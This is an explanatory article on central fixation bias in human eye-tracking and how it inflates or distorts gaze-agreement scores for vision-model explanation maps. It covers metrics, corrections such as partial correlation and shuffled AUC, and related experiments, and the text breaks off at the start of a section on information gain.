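# Central fixation bias as a confound when vision-model explanations are scored against human gaze

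## How explanation maps are compared with human gaze, and how the centre enters the score

Central fixation bias is the tendency of viewers to fixate near the centre of a picture more often than its content explains. Ordinary photographs draw even more gaze to the centre because photographers usually put the main subject near the middle, a habit called photographer bias. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), a study of central bias in image-recognition models, lists photographer bias and a viewing strategy of starting in the middle as the two main causes of centred gaze. A gaze recording alone cannot show whether a viewer looked at the centre because of this strategy or because the subject, such as a dog, was there.

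Vision models are neural networks that classify images, caption them or answer questions about them. To study how such a model reached its output, researchers often draw an explanation map, which marks the image regions said to have mattered, and compare it with recorded human gaze to get a gaze-agreement score. People look near the middle of almost any picture, so a map with most of its weight there will tend to score well whatever the model did with the image, and a map that marks something relevant near the edge will tend to score badly. This raises the question of whether researchers must correct for this central fixation bias before they can learn anything about a model's reasoning from the score.

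### From eye movements to a fixation map

The eyes move in jumps, and between jumps they rest on one spot for a few hundred milliseconds. Each rest is called a fixation. A fixation map is a smooth picture of where people looked, made from a list of fixations.

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, give the procedure step by step. They tracked the eyes of 25 people who were sorting photographs into six scene categories, such as lighthouse, office and desert. They threw out fixations outside the photograph, fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, and every trial that ran past about 7.6 seconds. They also dropped the first fixation of each trial, because it began on a calibration target before the photograph appeared. (Where such a target sits in mid-screen, keeping that fixation would put a central blob into every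 map.) Around each remaining fixation they placed a small hill of weight, 1 at the fixated point and falling to 1/58 at a distance of 58 pixels, or two degrees of visual angle. They multiplied each hill by the fixation's duration, added up all the hills from all the participants, and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. In symbols, with dₙ the duration of fixation n, xₙ its position and K the hill:

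F(x) = Σₙ dₙ · K(x − xₙ)

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, blur each fixation with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels on their screen. The width of the blur can shift scores by itself. So can the elicitation task, which is what people do while their gaze is tracked, such as looking freely, searching or categorizing.

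### Two kinds of explanation map

Grad-CAM is the standard gradient-based method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image a particular pattern appears.

1. Run the image through the network, keep the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer, and take the score y for one class, say "tiger cat", before the network converts scores to probabilities.
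2. For each cell (i, j) of each feature map, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), which is the rate at which the class score would change with that cell's activation.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map. This gives one importance weight per feature map: wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the feature maps in proportion to their weights and set negative cells to zero: L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ). The negative cells probably belong to other classes.
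5. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

Müller and colleagues stretched a grid of 14 × 14 cells over photographs 1,024 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square about 73 pixels on a side.

Attention weights come from a different mechanism. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. In every layer each token gathers information from the others, in proportions given by the attention matrix

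A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K hold two learned projections of the tokens, d is the length of each projected vector, and softmax makes every row a set of positive numbers that sum to 1. Classifiers of this kind carry one extra token that collects a summary of the whole image. Its row of A, laid back over the patches, is already a map.

A transformer has many attention matrices because each layer runs several attention "heads" in parallel. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, build on attention rollout, a common way to combine these matrices by averaging the heads and multiplying the results from layer to layer. Captioning models need a further step because they produce new weights for each word. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, averaged the weights over all the words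 of a caption, arranged the 196 resulting numbers in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarged it. Where a model had 32 heads, they reported the one that best matched human fixations, choosing it on some images and scoring it on others. This is sensible, but the score then describes the most human-like head, not the whole model.

Both kinds of map differ somewhat in meaning from a fixation map. An unfixated area in a human map is one that nobody looked at directly. A convolutional network, as Müller and colleagues point out, processes the entire image, so an unmarked area in a Grad-CAM map is one that the network processed but that did not contribute to the decision.

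### Why anyone compares them

Some researchers hope to learn about a model's inner workings from the comparison. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) treat eye-tracking data as ground truth for three families of network, on bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces. They measure the similarity between each image's fixation map and the explanation map for the predicted class, then average it over all images to get the score. The networks were not trained on gaze data, so the researchers regard any agreement as an emergent property of what the networks learned.

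A decade ago, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for a question-answering model with human attention maps on 1,374 pairs of questions and images. They found a rank correlation of 0.136, where random maps would give zero, and concluded that the model was surprisingly good at locating the regions it needed. But a random map has no more weight in the centre than elsewhere, so a map with only a blob in the centre might well score above zero too.

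Others have a more modest aim. Müller and colleagues note that people may lose trust in a classifier that relies on areas that make no sense to them, even when it performs just as well. Ayyar and colleagues score how well an explanation fits human intuition (plausibility) separately from how well it marks what the model used (faithfulness). *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces an explanation method for vision-language models, adds that agreement with people does not guarantee faithfulness.

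### The measures

Write P for the explanation map and Q for the fixation map, on the same grid. Pearson correlation asks whether the two rise and fall together across the cells:

r(P, Q) = Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √( Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)² · Σᵢ (Qᵢ − Q̄)² )

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to the ranks of the cell values, so only their order matters and a single very bright peak cannot dominate the score.

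Dice overlap compares the areas covered by the strongest cells of each map. If those areas are a and b, the score is 2|a ∩ b| / (|a| + |b|). Müller and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of every map. When the two areas are equal in size, the score is the share of one that lies inside the other.

Normalized scanpath saliency, or NSS, uses the fixations themselves and skips the blurring. It rescales the explanation map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and averages its values at the N fixated points:

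NSS = (1/N) Σₙ (P(xₙ) − P̄) / σ(P)

A score of 1 means that people looked, on average, at places one standard deviation above the map's mean.

The area under the curve, AUC, treats the map as a detector of fixations. Set a threshold, count the share of fixations above it and the share of other pixels above it, plot one against the other as the threshold falls, and measure the area beneath the line. The same number is the probability that the map gives a fixated point a higher value than a comparison point, so 0.5 is chance. Standard AUC takes its comparison points from the whole frame, most of which is not the middle, and a central blob therefore wins many of these contests. (Shuffled AUC takes them from fixations on other images instead.)

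### Ceiling, centre prior and partial correlation

People look at different parts of an image, so a model shouldn't be expected to score a perfect 1. The human ceiling is how well people agree with one another under the same measure. Christian and colleagues use the average correlation between pairs of participants, which was 0.272 in one of their tasks and 0.248 in the other. Bylinskii and colleagues measure how well one group of viewers predicts another as the groups grow, then extrapolate to an unlimited number of viewers. The two methods give very different ceilings, so a model's "percentage of human agreement" depends heavily on which one its evaluators used. Neither ceiling can be calculated for Stefani and colleagues' chest X-rays, because a single radiologist supplied all the gaze data.

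A centre prior is a map that ignores the image at hand. Bylinskii and colleagues use a Gaussian stretched to the shape of the picture. Christian and colleagues average the fixation maps of the other 199 images in their set, leaving out the image they are scoring, since otherwise the prior would contain part of the answer. Here is how the Gaussian did on MIT300, a set of 300 photographs that 39 people viewed freely for two seconds each, as Bylinskii and colleagues report it:

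| Map | Pearson | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform map (chance) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Centre prior | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| One other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 |

The credit given for predicting the centre depends on the measure. Under AUC, the centre prior covers two thirds of the distance from chance to the ceiling and does nearly as well as a real person who looked at the picture. Under NSS, it covers 28 percent of the distance.

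Partial correlation is one way of withdrawing that credit. (Information gain, which counts how much better than the prior a map predicts each fixation, is another.) With H the human map, M the model's map and C the centre prior:

r(H, M given C) = ( r(H,M) − r(H,C) · r(M,C) ) / √( (1 − r(H,C)²) · (1 − r(M,C)²) )

This amounts to using a straight-line fit to predict H and M separately from C, then correlating the residuals. The ceiling needs the same correction. When Christian and colleagues applied it, their ceilings fell from 0.272 to 0.237 and from 0.248 to 0.203, so some of the agreement between people also came from a shared tendency to look at the centre.

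A fault of this method is that it removes everything that lines up with the prior, including fixations that landed in the middle because the subject was there. On photographs with strong photographer bias, a model that correctly marks the centred subject loses credit, as does a model that marks the centre regardless of the image.

### A worked example

Take a picture that is only five cells wide, with an object on the right. Human fixations are distributed as (0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15, 0.25), the centre prior is (0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05), and a model's map, which marks the object, is (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60). Each row has mean 0.20. Subtracting it leaves:

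| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.070 |
| Centre prior | −0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.135 |
| Model | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.215 |

Multiplying the rows cell by cell and adding up gives 0.075 for human and prior, 0.030 for human and model, and −0.0675 for model and prior. The correlations follow:

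- r(H,C) = 0.075 / √(0.070 × 0.135) ≈ 0.77
- r(H,M) = 0.030 / √(0.070 × 0.215) ≈ 0.24
- r(M,C) = −0.0675 / √(0.215 × 0.135) ≈ −0.40

On raw scores, a map that ignores the picture beats the map that found the object by 0.77 to 0.24. Now take the prior out:

r(H, M given C) = (0.245 + 0.772 × 0.396) / √(0.405 × 0.843) ≈ 0.550 / 0.584 ≈ 0.94

This five-cell example only illustrates the arithmetic. With so few cells, almost any pattern can produce a large coefficient, and the 0.94 measures fit only to the 40 percent of the human map's variance that the prior leaves unexplained. The scores also depend on the correlation measure. On the same cells, Spearman correlation is 0.55 for the model, 0.54 for the prior, and 0.73 for the model after correction.

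Turning the formula around shows where the raw score comes from:

r(H,M) = r(H,C) · r(M,C) + r(H, M given C) · √( (1 − r(H,C)²) · (1 − r(M,C)²) )

The first term is the centre's contribution. For the map that marks the object, it is 0.77 × (−0.40), or about −0.31, and the second term is about +0.55. Suppose another model produces (0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05), a central blob that leans slightly to the left, away from the object. Its raw score is 0.69, with +0.75 from the centre and −0.06 from the rest of the map. Its corrected score is −0.38, so the correction reverses the order of the two models.

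Central weight can raise a map's score whatever the image shows. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested six saliency models, which predict where people look, on webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults viewing news images. A map containing only a Gaussian at the centre reached an AUC of 0.715, higher than all six models. When Sirotkina drew the comparison points from gaze on other images, that map's AUC fell to 0.502, which is about chance. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) reports the same effect for scanpaths (ordered sequences of fixations): a policy of always looking at the centre scores high.

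It is hard to tell how much centre bias inflates a score when the results table has no centre-only baseline. Ayyar and colleagues include this baseline when they test faithfulness by altering the image, because classification datasets usually put a single object near the middle, but they omit it from their gaze comparisons. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.807 on photographs of Mexican buildings, and a reader cannot tell how close a centre-only map would have come. The centre-only score of 0.78 on MIT300 comes from different pictures, so it cannot answer that question, but it is high enough that the missing baseline matters.

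Centre bias can also make scores too low when maps mark relevant content away from the middle. Müller and colleagues noticed that in their landscape photographs, which showed deserts and wheat fields, people's gaze drifted to the centre even when nothing informative was there. An explanation map that leaves such a centre blank and marks the horizon scores lower because of the mismatch, although it may accurately record what the classifier used.

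## The same pictures viewed under four tasks: how strong the central bias is in people

To correct a score for central bias, we need a rough idea of how strong the bias is and whether it changes with the viewer's task. Comparing published gaze datasets doesn't settle whether the task matters, because the datasets usually differ in their pictures as well as their tasks.

*Task-dependence in scene perception* (Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem by using the same 30 photographs for four tasks. Thirty-two students wearing eye-tracking glasses stood 2.7 metres from a projector screen and looked at each photograph for eight seconds. Two tasks were to count the people or the animals in the picture, and the other two were to guess the country or the time of day in which it was taken. A multiple-choice question followed every picture, and a right answer earned five cents.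 Every student did all four tasks and saw each photograph under two of them.

Before each photograph appeared, the student looked at a cross for three seconds. The cross could be at any of 15 points on a grid that covered most of the screen. Judging by the grid's layout, it was about 10 degrees of visual angle from the centre on average, so the starting position can't explain why students looked near the centre right after the photograph appeared.

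The measure of bias is the mean distance of gaze from the centre of the picture:

Δ(t) = (1/mn) Σⱼ Σₖ ‖xⱼₖ(t) − c‖

Here xⱼₖ(t) is the point that viewer j looks at on picture k at time t, c is the centre of the picture, and m and n are the numbers of viewers and pictures. A smaller distance means a stronger bias. The photographs were 40.6 degrees wide and 20.1 degrees high, and fixations spread evenly over a rectangle of that size would be 12 degrees from its centre on average. Backhaus and colleagues measured these distances, in degrees:

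| Time since the picture appeared | Counting people | Counting animals | Guessing the country | Guessing the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 ms | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 400–800 ms | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 800–1,200 ms | 9.7 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 1,200–8,000 ms | 10.4 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

The shortfall from 12 degrees is a rough measure of the bias. In the first 400 milliseconds, it is 6.2 to 6.4 degrees in every task, with no reliable difference between any two tasks. Between 400 and 800 milliseconds, people guessing the time of day already differ from people counting animals. After 1,200 milliseconds, the shortfall is 2.3 degrees for guessing and 1.1 degrees for counting, so the late bias is about twice as strong in the guessing task.

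Some of the shortfall is photographer bias. All the tasks used the same photographs, so the contents of the pictures alone can't explain the difference between tasks. But the task changes which contents matter. For example, a shadow that indicates the time of day may well be in a different part of the picture from a bird that someone has to count.

Gaze can also be clustered without being central. Backhaus and colleagues measured clustering with entropy, S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of fixations in cell i of a 128 × 128 grid. Fixations spread evenly over the grid would give the maximum of 14 bits. Participants who counted people had the lowest entropy of the four groups, 13.05 bits, yet they looked farther from the centre than participants who were guessing. Their gaze probably gathered on faces and bodies, wherever those were in the picture.

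Free viewing, the usual way of recording gaze for saliency models, was not one of the four tasks. Backhaus and Engbert (2024), in *How body postures affect gaze control in scene viewing*, compared it with guessing the time of day, using the same photographs and 31 new participants. Late gaze was 9.9 degrees from the centre in free viewing and 9.3 degrees when guessing. Free viewing always came first, so participants had already seen every picture when they guessed, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of seeing the pictures again. A second experiment, in which participants counted animals, gives more support to the original result, with late distances of 10.6 to 10.9 degrees across four body postures, close to the 10.9 in the table. Hayes and Henderson also found that people were 18 percent less centre-biased when searching scenes than when memorizing them.

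However, in *The Central Bias in Day-to-Day Viewing*, Ioannidou, Hermens and Hodgson (2016) recorded gaze with mobile eye trackers during three everyday tasks and found a central bias that did not depend on the task. But they measured the centre relative to the wearer's head, so someone could inspect every corner of a picture by turning their head while keeping their eyes straight ahead.

### What draws gaze to the middle

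Chakraborty, Samaras and Zelinsky (2022), in *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search*, suspect that the centre bias is a mixture of many weak biases. Experiments on its causes mostly support this. The causes matter for scoring because some come from the pictures, some from the viewer and some from the laboratory.

Photographer bias alone doesn't explain why people look at the centre of pictures. The classic test is Tatler (2007), *The central fixation bias in scene viewing*. According to Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes*, it included photographs whose content was mostly off to one side, and viewers still favoured the centre. This test doesn't rule out that people look in the middle out of habit because they have seen so many well-framed photographs. If so, the habit forms early. *Infants'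 center bias in free viewing of real-world scenes* reports the bias in 48 infants aged 5 to 20 months, who can't have seen many photographs. The bias was weaker when the most eye-catching part of the scene was near the edge, so content also affected where they looked.

Much of the early bias seems to come from the way laboratories present pictures, which appear suddenly on a blank screen. Rothkegel, Trukenbrod and colleagues (2016), in *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing*, ran four experiments with Tatler's 120 photographs to test what happens when people have to wait before moving their eyes. A cross marked the starting point and stayed on the picture for a set delay. Once it vanished, people could look freely for five seconds.

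In the first experiment, the cross was near the left or right edge, and each of 40 people had a single delay between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds. Gaze went closest to the centre when there was no delay. A delay of 125 milliseconds weakened the central bias considerably, 250 milliseconds weakened it a little more, and longer delays had almost no further effect. Another 20 people, who started from points on a ring around the centre, showed the same early effect, which was gone after about 600 milliseconds.

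The best predictor was the time between the picture's appearance and the first eye movement. Early first movements landed near the centre. They landed farther out as the wait grew from about 150 to 400 milliseconds, and longer waits made no further difference. Rothkegel and colleagues tested 24 people in blocks of trials with delays of 0 to 125 milliseconds and found that the delay had no separate effect once they accounted for this waiting time. Mueller, Grimm and Einhäuser (2025), in *No robust evidence for an effect of head-movement propensity on central bias*, found the same link between waiting time and landing point in a different laboratory with different photographs.

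Rothkegel and colleagues then simulated the eye movements with five models. Only one of them reproduced the early dip toward the centre. It begins each trial with extra activation in the middle of the picture, which fades while the eye rests on the cross. They also measured how well each model predicted real fixations:

gain = log₂ u(x, y) + 14

where u(x, y) is the probability that the model assigns to the grid cell where the fixation landed. The grid has 128 × 128 = 2¹⁴ cells, so a uniform map has a gain of zero. A map with nothing but a central blob predicted the earliest free fixations about as well as a map of where all 94 participants had looked on that very picture. For later fixations the gain of the blob fell toward zero. (The map of all fixations includes the late ones, so it isn't the best possible predictor of the early ones. Even so, it contains information about the picture,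 and the blob contains none.)

People may look quickly to the middle of a picture as a strategy rather than by reflex. The eye sees fine detail only in a small area around the point of fixation, and the centre is a good place from which to get the gist of a scene and reach the rest of it. Tatler's subtitle describes the bias as "selecting an optimal viewing position". Rothkegel and colleagues leave both explanations open, since they would produce much the same data in their experiments. The Potsdam table shows no early difference between tasks, which also fits either one. *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks* slightly favours strategy. In an experiment that controlled where the eyes started, people had a stronger centre bias when exploring pictures than when doing mental arithmetic, whereas a pure reflex to a new image should not differ much between the two tasks.

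Central bias may also arise because the eye tends to return to the middle of its socket. In most experiments, a person with their head on a chin rest faces the centre of the screen, so this resting position points the eye at the centre of the picture. In *Motor “laziness” constrains fixation selection in real-world tasks*, Burlingham, Sendhilnathan and colleagues (2024) recorded people's gaze during nine everyday activities, including driving, shopping for snacks and building with Lego. About 95 percent of fixations were within the central 35 degrees of the field of view, and the fixations farthest from the centre were the shortest. They speculate that this saves muscular effort, but they did not measure effort, and the spread of gaze differed a lot between activities.

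Two results make it unlikely that central bias for pictures on a screen comes mainly from a preference for keeping the eyes near the middle of their sockets. Mueller and colleagues showed 32 people the same 84 photographs in two sizes, 38.2 and 19.1 degrees wide. The median distance of fixations from the centre on the small pictures was 0.494 times that on the large ones. If a preference for small eye rotations were the main cause, it should have pulled gaze inward more on the large pictures than on the small ones, and the ratio would have been well above one half. They also tested whether people who tend to turn their heads toward things, and so use less of their eyes' range, look more centrally when their heads are fixed. The correlation was 0.11 after they excluded one extreme participant. With about 30 people, the study could reliably detect only a strong correlation, so a weak link remains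 possible.

Backhaus and Engbert also found that gaze was 0.28 degrees closer to the centre when people stood freely than when they sat with a chin rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if eye rotation explained the central bias, because a fixed head should make eye rotation matter more. The effect of posture was also smaller than the 0.43-degree difference between free viewing and guessing.

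### The centre of the screen or the centre of the picture

Most laboratories show the picture in the middle of the screen, so the picture and the screen have the same centre. Bindemann (2010), in *Scene and screen center bias early eye movements in scene viewing*, had people search for a person in scenes shifted sideways, and found that early eye movements were biased toward both centres. But the shift was only about 3.7 degrees and the scenes were about 22 degrees wide, so the centre of the screen was always inside the picture.

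Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, used smaller pictures and a bigger screen to separate the centre of the picture from the centre of the screen. Twenty students looked at a marker at one of nine points, and a square photograph 13.7 degrees wide then appeared to its left or right. The centre of the photograph was 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees from the marker. The first eye movement tended to stop short of that centre, especially when the centre was far from the marker. For the second eye movement, the fitted peak of the landing points was less than half a degree from the centre of the photograph at all three distances.

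This offers another explanation for the pull toward the screen centre that Bindemann found. His markers were near the corners of the display, and eye movements that fall short of a shifted picture's centre can look like an effect of the screen. Mairon and Ben-Shahar do not rule out a real screen effect, but their results make it harder to infer one from the earlier data.

They also found that first eye movements that began very early stayed near the marker, while later ones landed closer to the centre of the picture. Rothkegel and colleagues found the reverse. The difference probably comes from the layout. The starting point in the Potsdam experiment was always inside the picture, whereas in this study the eye often had to travel to a picture off to one side, and a movement that began within 150 milliseconds was guided by barely any information about where the picture was.

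A weakness of this design is that moving a photograph also moves its subject. Wassan-Aklilu and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Which Geometric Center Drives Center Bias in Free Viewing?*, partly addressed this by covering scenes with irregular masks that left only a polygon-shaped region visible. In a pilot with 20 people, the first fixation after the starting marker followed the shape of the polygon more than the image content or the centre of the monitor. A second experiment with 25 people used polygons designed to separate several kinds of geometric centre, and early gaze landed closest to the visible region's centre of mass. Content still had some influence. This is a conference poster covering only early looking, but it gives the best evidence so far that the visible shape can attract gaze by itself.

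### Which fixations to keep

Researchers usually discard the fixation left over from the starting marker, as Müller and colleagues did. Mairon and Ben-Shahar's data support this practice, since about 84 percent of these fixations were within one degree of the marker and so carried no information about the image. Discarding them does not remove the central bias, though, because the next fixations are the most central of the trial. In Rothkegel and colleagues' experiments, gaze took up to about two seconds to settle into its later pattern.

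Short viewing times therefore produce more central fixation maps. If we weight each window in the Potsdam table by its length, people guessing the time of day look on average about 4.0 degrees closer to the center over the first two seconds than if they looked uniformly across the image, and 2.7 degrees closer over all eight. For people counting animals, the differences are 3.2 and 1.6 degrees. These estimates apply the late average from 1,200 milliseconds onward, which is only roughly accurate. Cutting a trial from eight seconds to two raises the bias by about half when people guess the time and doubles it when they count animals. The two-second viewing time in MIT300 probably contributed to the central Gaussian's high AUC there.

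One remedy is to drop fixations from the first second or so. But people agree most on early fixations, so dropping them lowers the human ceiling along with the bias. And if the model's task is one that people finish at a glance, such as telling a desert from an office, the early fixations may be most of what there is to compare. Scoring early and late fixations separately keeps all the data and shows whether a model's agreement with people comes only from the period when nearly everyone is looking at the middle.

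For new recordings, Rothkegel and colleagues recommend leaving the marker on the screen for about 125 milliseconds after the picture appears. They would also spread the starting points evenly over the picture, or even favour the edges, because the eye will cross the middle on its way to the other side. A central marker is the worst choice, since when ten people started from the centre with no delay, the bias was stronger than in any other experiment and took about a second to fall to the level of the others. Spreading the markers without adding a delay has limited benefit. Backhaus and colleagues used 15 starting points and removed the marker as soon as the picture appeared, and still found gaze less than 6 degrees from the centre in the first 400 milliseconds.

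### Why a centre prior from one task does not fit another

None of this can repair an existing dataset, and most gaze-agreement scores rely on one. Users of these datasets have to remove the bias afterwards with a centre prior. Backhaus and colleagues' results show what can go wrong when that prior comes from a different task. They tested DeepGaze2, then the leading model on the MIT saliency benchmark, with a centre bias taken from another dataset. For people guessing the country, it predicted fixations 0.73 bits better than a uniform map, which uses no information about the picture. For people counting animals, it did 0.10 bits worse than the uniform map. Backhaus and colleagues note that the guessers' stronger central bias may partly explain the gap. The model also favoured the sort of content that attracts free viewers, so the prior is unlikely to be the full explanation.

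The effect of a mismatched prior depends on the correction. The linear fit in partial correlation can make the prior taller or flatter but can't make it wider. If the prior comes from a task with tightly central gaze and the fixations come from a search task, some of the search task's broader central tendency stays in the corrected score. In shuffled AUC, the mismatch affects the comparison points. Suppose these came from people guessing the time of day, at 9.7 degrees from the centre, and the fixations under test came from people counting animals, at 10.9 degrees. A map that got brighter toward the edges would then tend to score above chance whatever the picture showed, and a central blob would tend to score below chance.

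The safest prior comes from the same task, with the same viewing time and the same fixations left out. It should also scale with the picture, as Mueller and colleagues' results at two picture sizes suggest, and stay centred on the picture when the picture is off to one side of the screen. Averaging the fixation maps of the other images in a dataset, as Christian and colleagues did, can meet these conditions as long as the average doesn't mix tasks.

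The human ceiling also depends on the task. Backhaus and colleagues predicted each person's fixations from those of everyone else who had done the same task on the same photograph. The gain over a uniform map was 1.19 bits per fixation for counting people and 0.75 for counting animals. When they used the maps from counting people to predict gaze in the other three tasks, the gain was between about 0.4 and 0.6 bits. A model that perfectly matched gaze from the people-counting task would therefore look mediocre against gaze from any of the other tasks, even on the same photographs.

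## Saliency models that predicted gaze worse than their own centre bias

Central fixation bias first became a problem in evaluating saliency models, which predict where people look. Researchers had developed corrections for it before Grad-CAM existed, and anyone scoring an explanation map can use them too.

Centre bias can account for most of a saliency model's apparent success. Hayes and Henderson (2020), in *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention*, tested three well-known saliency models. In two of three viewing tasks, every model predicted gaze worse than an average of its own maps, which contains no information about the picture on the screen.

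### Three models and their own averages

The three models, now historical, date from 1998 to 2009. They are based on the idea that people look at places that differ from their surroundings in simple features, whatever objects are there. Two, the Itti and Koch model and graph-based visual saliency (GBVS), measure local differences in colour, brightness and edge orientation. The third, attention by information maximization (AIM), gives high values to regions whose features are statistically unusual. GBVS also serves as a baseline for captioning models.

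GBVS, AIM and the Itti and Koch model all tend to produce maps that are brighter in the middle. Hayes and Henderson measured this centre bias by running each model on 459 photographs from MIT1003, a public set of images with gaze recordings, and averaging its maps. GBVS had the strongest bias. The bias was 17.3 percent weaker in the Itti and Koch model and 47.4 percent weaker in AIM. Each model's average map served as its baseline.

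The gaze data came from three groups of students, who looked at each scene for 12 seconds. A group of 65 memorized 40 scenes, and a group of 50 rated how much they liked 50 scenes. The third group, of 38, searched for small letter Ls in the same 40 scenes the first group memorized. Hayes and Henderson excluded the search scenes that actually contained letters, so that fixations on the letters could not affect the result. Every trial began with a cross at the centre.

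The score was the squared Pearson correlation, which is the share of the fixation map's variance that a map explains. The table gives each full model's score minus the score of its own centre bias, in percentage points:

| Model | Memorizing | Rating | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBVS | −8.1 | −13.3 | +4.8 |
| Itti and Koch | −25.5 | −25.8 | +6.8 |
| AIM | −33.2 | −32.5 | +5.3 |

The models predicted gaze better than their baselines only in the search task. Their maps were the same as in the memorization task because the pictures were the same, but people looked at the centre less when searching, so the baselines predicted their gaze less well.

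A saliency model can predict gaze worse than its own centre bias if it gives too much weight to scene-specific information, even when that information is useful. In a simple example, a model's map is the sum of a central blob and a scene-specific part, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The blob has a correlation of 0.6 with the fixation map, and the scene-specific part has a correlation of 0.2. The whole map then has a correlation of (0.6 + 0.2)/√2 ≈ 0.57, so it explains 32 percent of the variance in the fixation map, while the blob alone explains 36 percent. If the model gave the scene-specific part a third of its current weight, the whole map would explain 40 percent.

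AIM probably did so badly because its central blob is faint. Correlation ignores contrast, so the blob by itself scores as well as a bright one of the same shape, but in the full map the scene-specific part outweighs it. The result shows that these models depended heavily on the centre, but it doesn't show that colour and contrast have no influence on gaze. A regression with the centre and the saliency map as separate predictors can find the best weight for each. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* (Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz, 2017) proposes a similar method using generalized linear mixed models. An explanation map that scores below a central blob may likewise still contain some information about where people look.

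Some researchers had suggested that simple features matter mainly in the first moments of viewing. Hayes and Henderson tested this by building fixation maps from each viewer's first fixation, then from the first two, and so on. In the memorization and rating tasks, the centre bias alone predicted fixations better than the full models at every stage.

### Meaning maps and an off-centre start

The models did poorly even though gaze could be predicted better than by centre bias alone. Hayes and Henderson also tested "meaning maps". They cut each scene into 300 small and 108 large overlapping circles and asked people to rate how informative or recognizable each circle was, without showing them the rest of the scene. They averaged and smoothed the ratings into a map, then multiplied it by a saliency model's centre bias. On average, these maps explained 9.7 percentage points more variance than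 the centre bias alone in the memorization task, 10.3 more in the rating task and 10.0 more in the search task.

A possible objection is that meaningful things are often in the middle of photographs, where viewers start and tend to look anyway. Peacock, Hayes and Henderson (2020), in *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience*, tried to weaken the bias during recording. Thirty students viewed 20 scenes freely for eight seconds each. They started from a cross at a random point on one of two circles around the centre, and had to keep looking at it for half a second after the scene appeared. Their gaze was significantly less central than in an earlier experiment that was the same except for a central cross.

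They scored the maps with and without centre bias. To remove it from GBVS, they rescaled each map to mean 0 and variance 1, then did the same for each pixel across all the maps. These are the percentages of variance explained:

| Map | Start | With centre bias | Without centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Central | 39 | 33 |
| Meaning | Off-centre | 40 | 33 |
| GBVS | Central | 24 | 8 |
| GBVS | Off-centre | 26 | 7 |

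Changing the starting point had almost no effect on the scores, but removing the centre bias from the maps had a large one. With the off-centre start, removing it cut the GBVS score by about three quarters and the meaning maps' score by less than a fifth. Evidently people still looked at the middle often enough for a map weighted towards the centre to score better, whether they looked there from habit or because of what was there. Scores therefore still need to be corrected for centre bias, even with better recording procedures.

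The hardest test for the meaning maps compared them without centre bias against GBVS with centre bias. The meaning maps still scored higher, at 33 percent against 26 percent for GBVS, but with only 20 scenes the difference was borderline (95 percent confidence interval −0.1 to 15 points). On the first fixation alone, GBVS scored slightly higher, though not significantly.

Peacock and colleagues also used a test that needs no centre prior. They compared each scene's map with the fixations on all 20 scenes. A map that captures only a general central tendency should match the other scenes' fixations about as well as its own scene's. The squared correlation was higher for the map's own scene, by 0.23 for meaning maps and 0.12 for GBVS, so even GBVS predicted something specific to each scene. Researchers could easily run this test on explanation maps, since it only requires shuffling data they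 already have.

### Two corrected scores

Shuffled AUC changes the points that a map has to tell apart. Let x₁ … x_N be the fixations on the image and y₁ … y_K be fixations that people made on other images. Then

shuffled AUC = (1/NK) Σₙ Σₖ s(xₙ, yₖ)

where s is 1 if the map has a higher value at xₙ than at yₖ, ½ if the values are equal, and 0 otherwise. On MIT300, Bylinskii and colleagues measured a shuffled AUC of 0.51 for their central Gaussian and 0.81 for the human ceiling, both well below the standard AUC.

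Information gain keeps the central fixations and asks how much better a map predicts them than a centre prior does. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, proposed measuring saliency models in this way. The map P and the prior C must both be probability distributions over the image:

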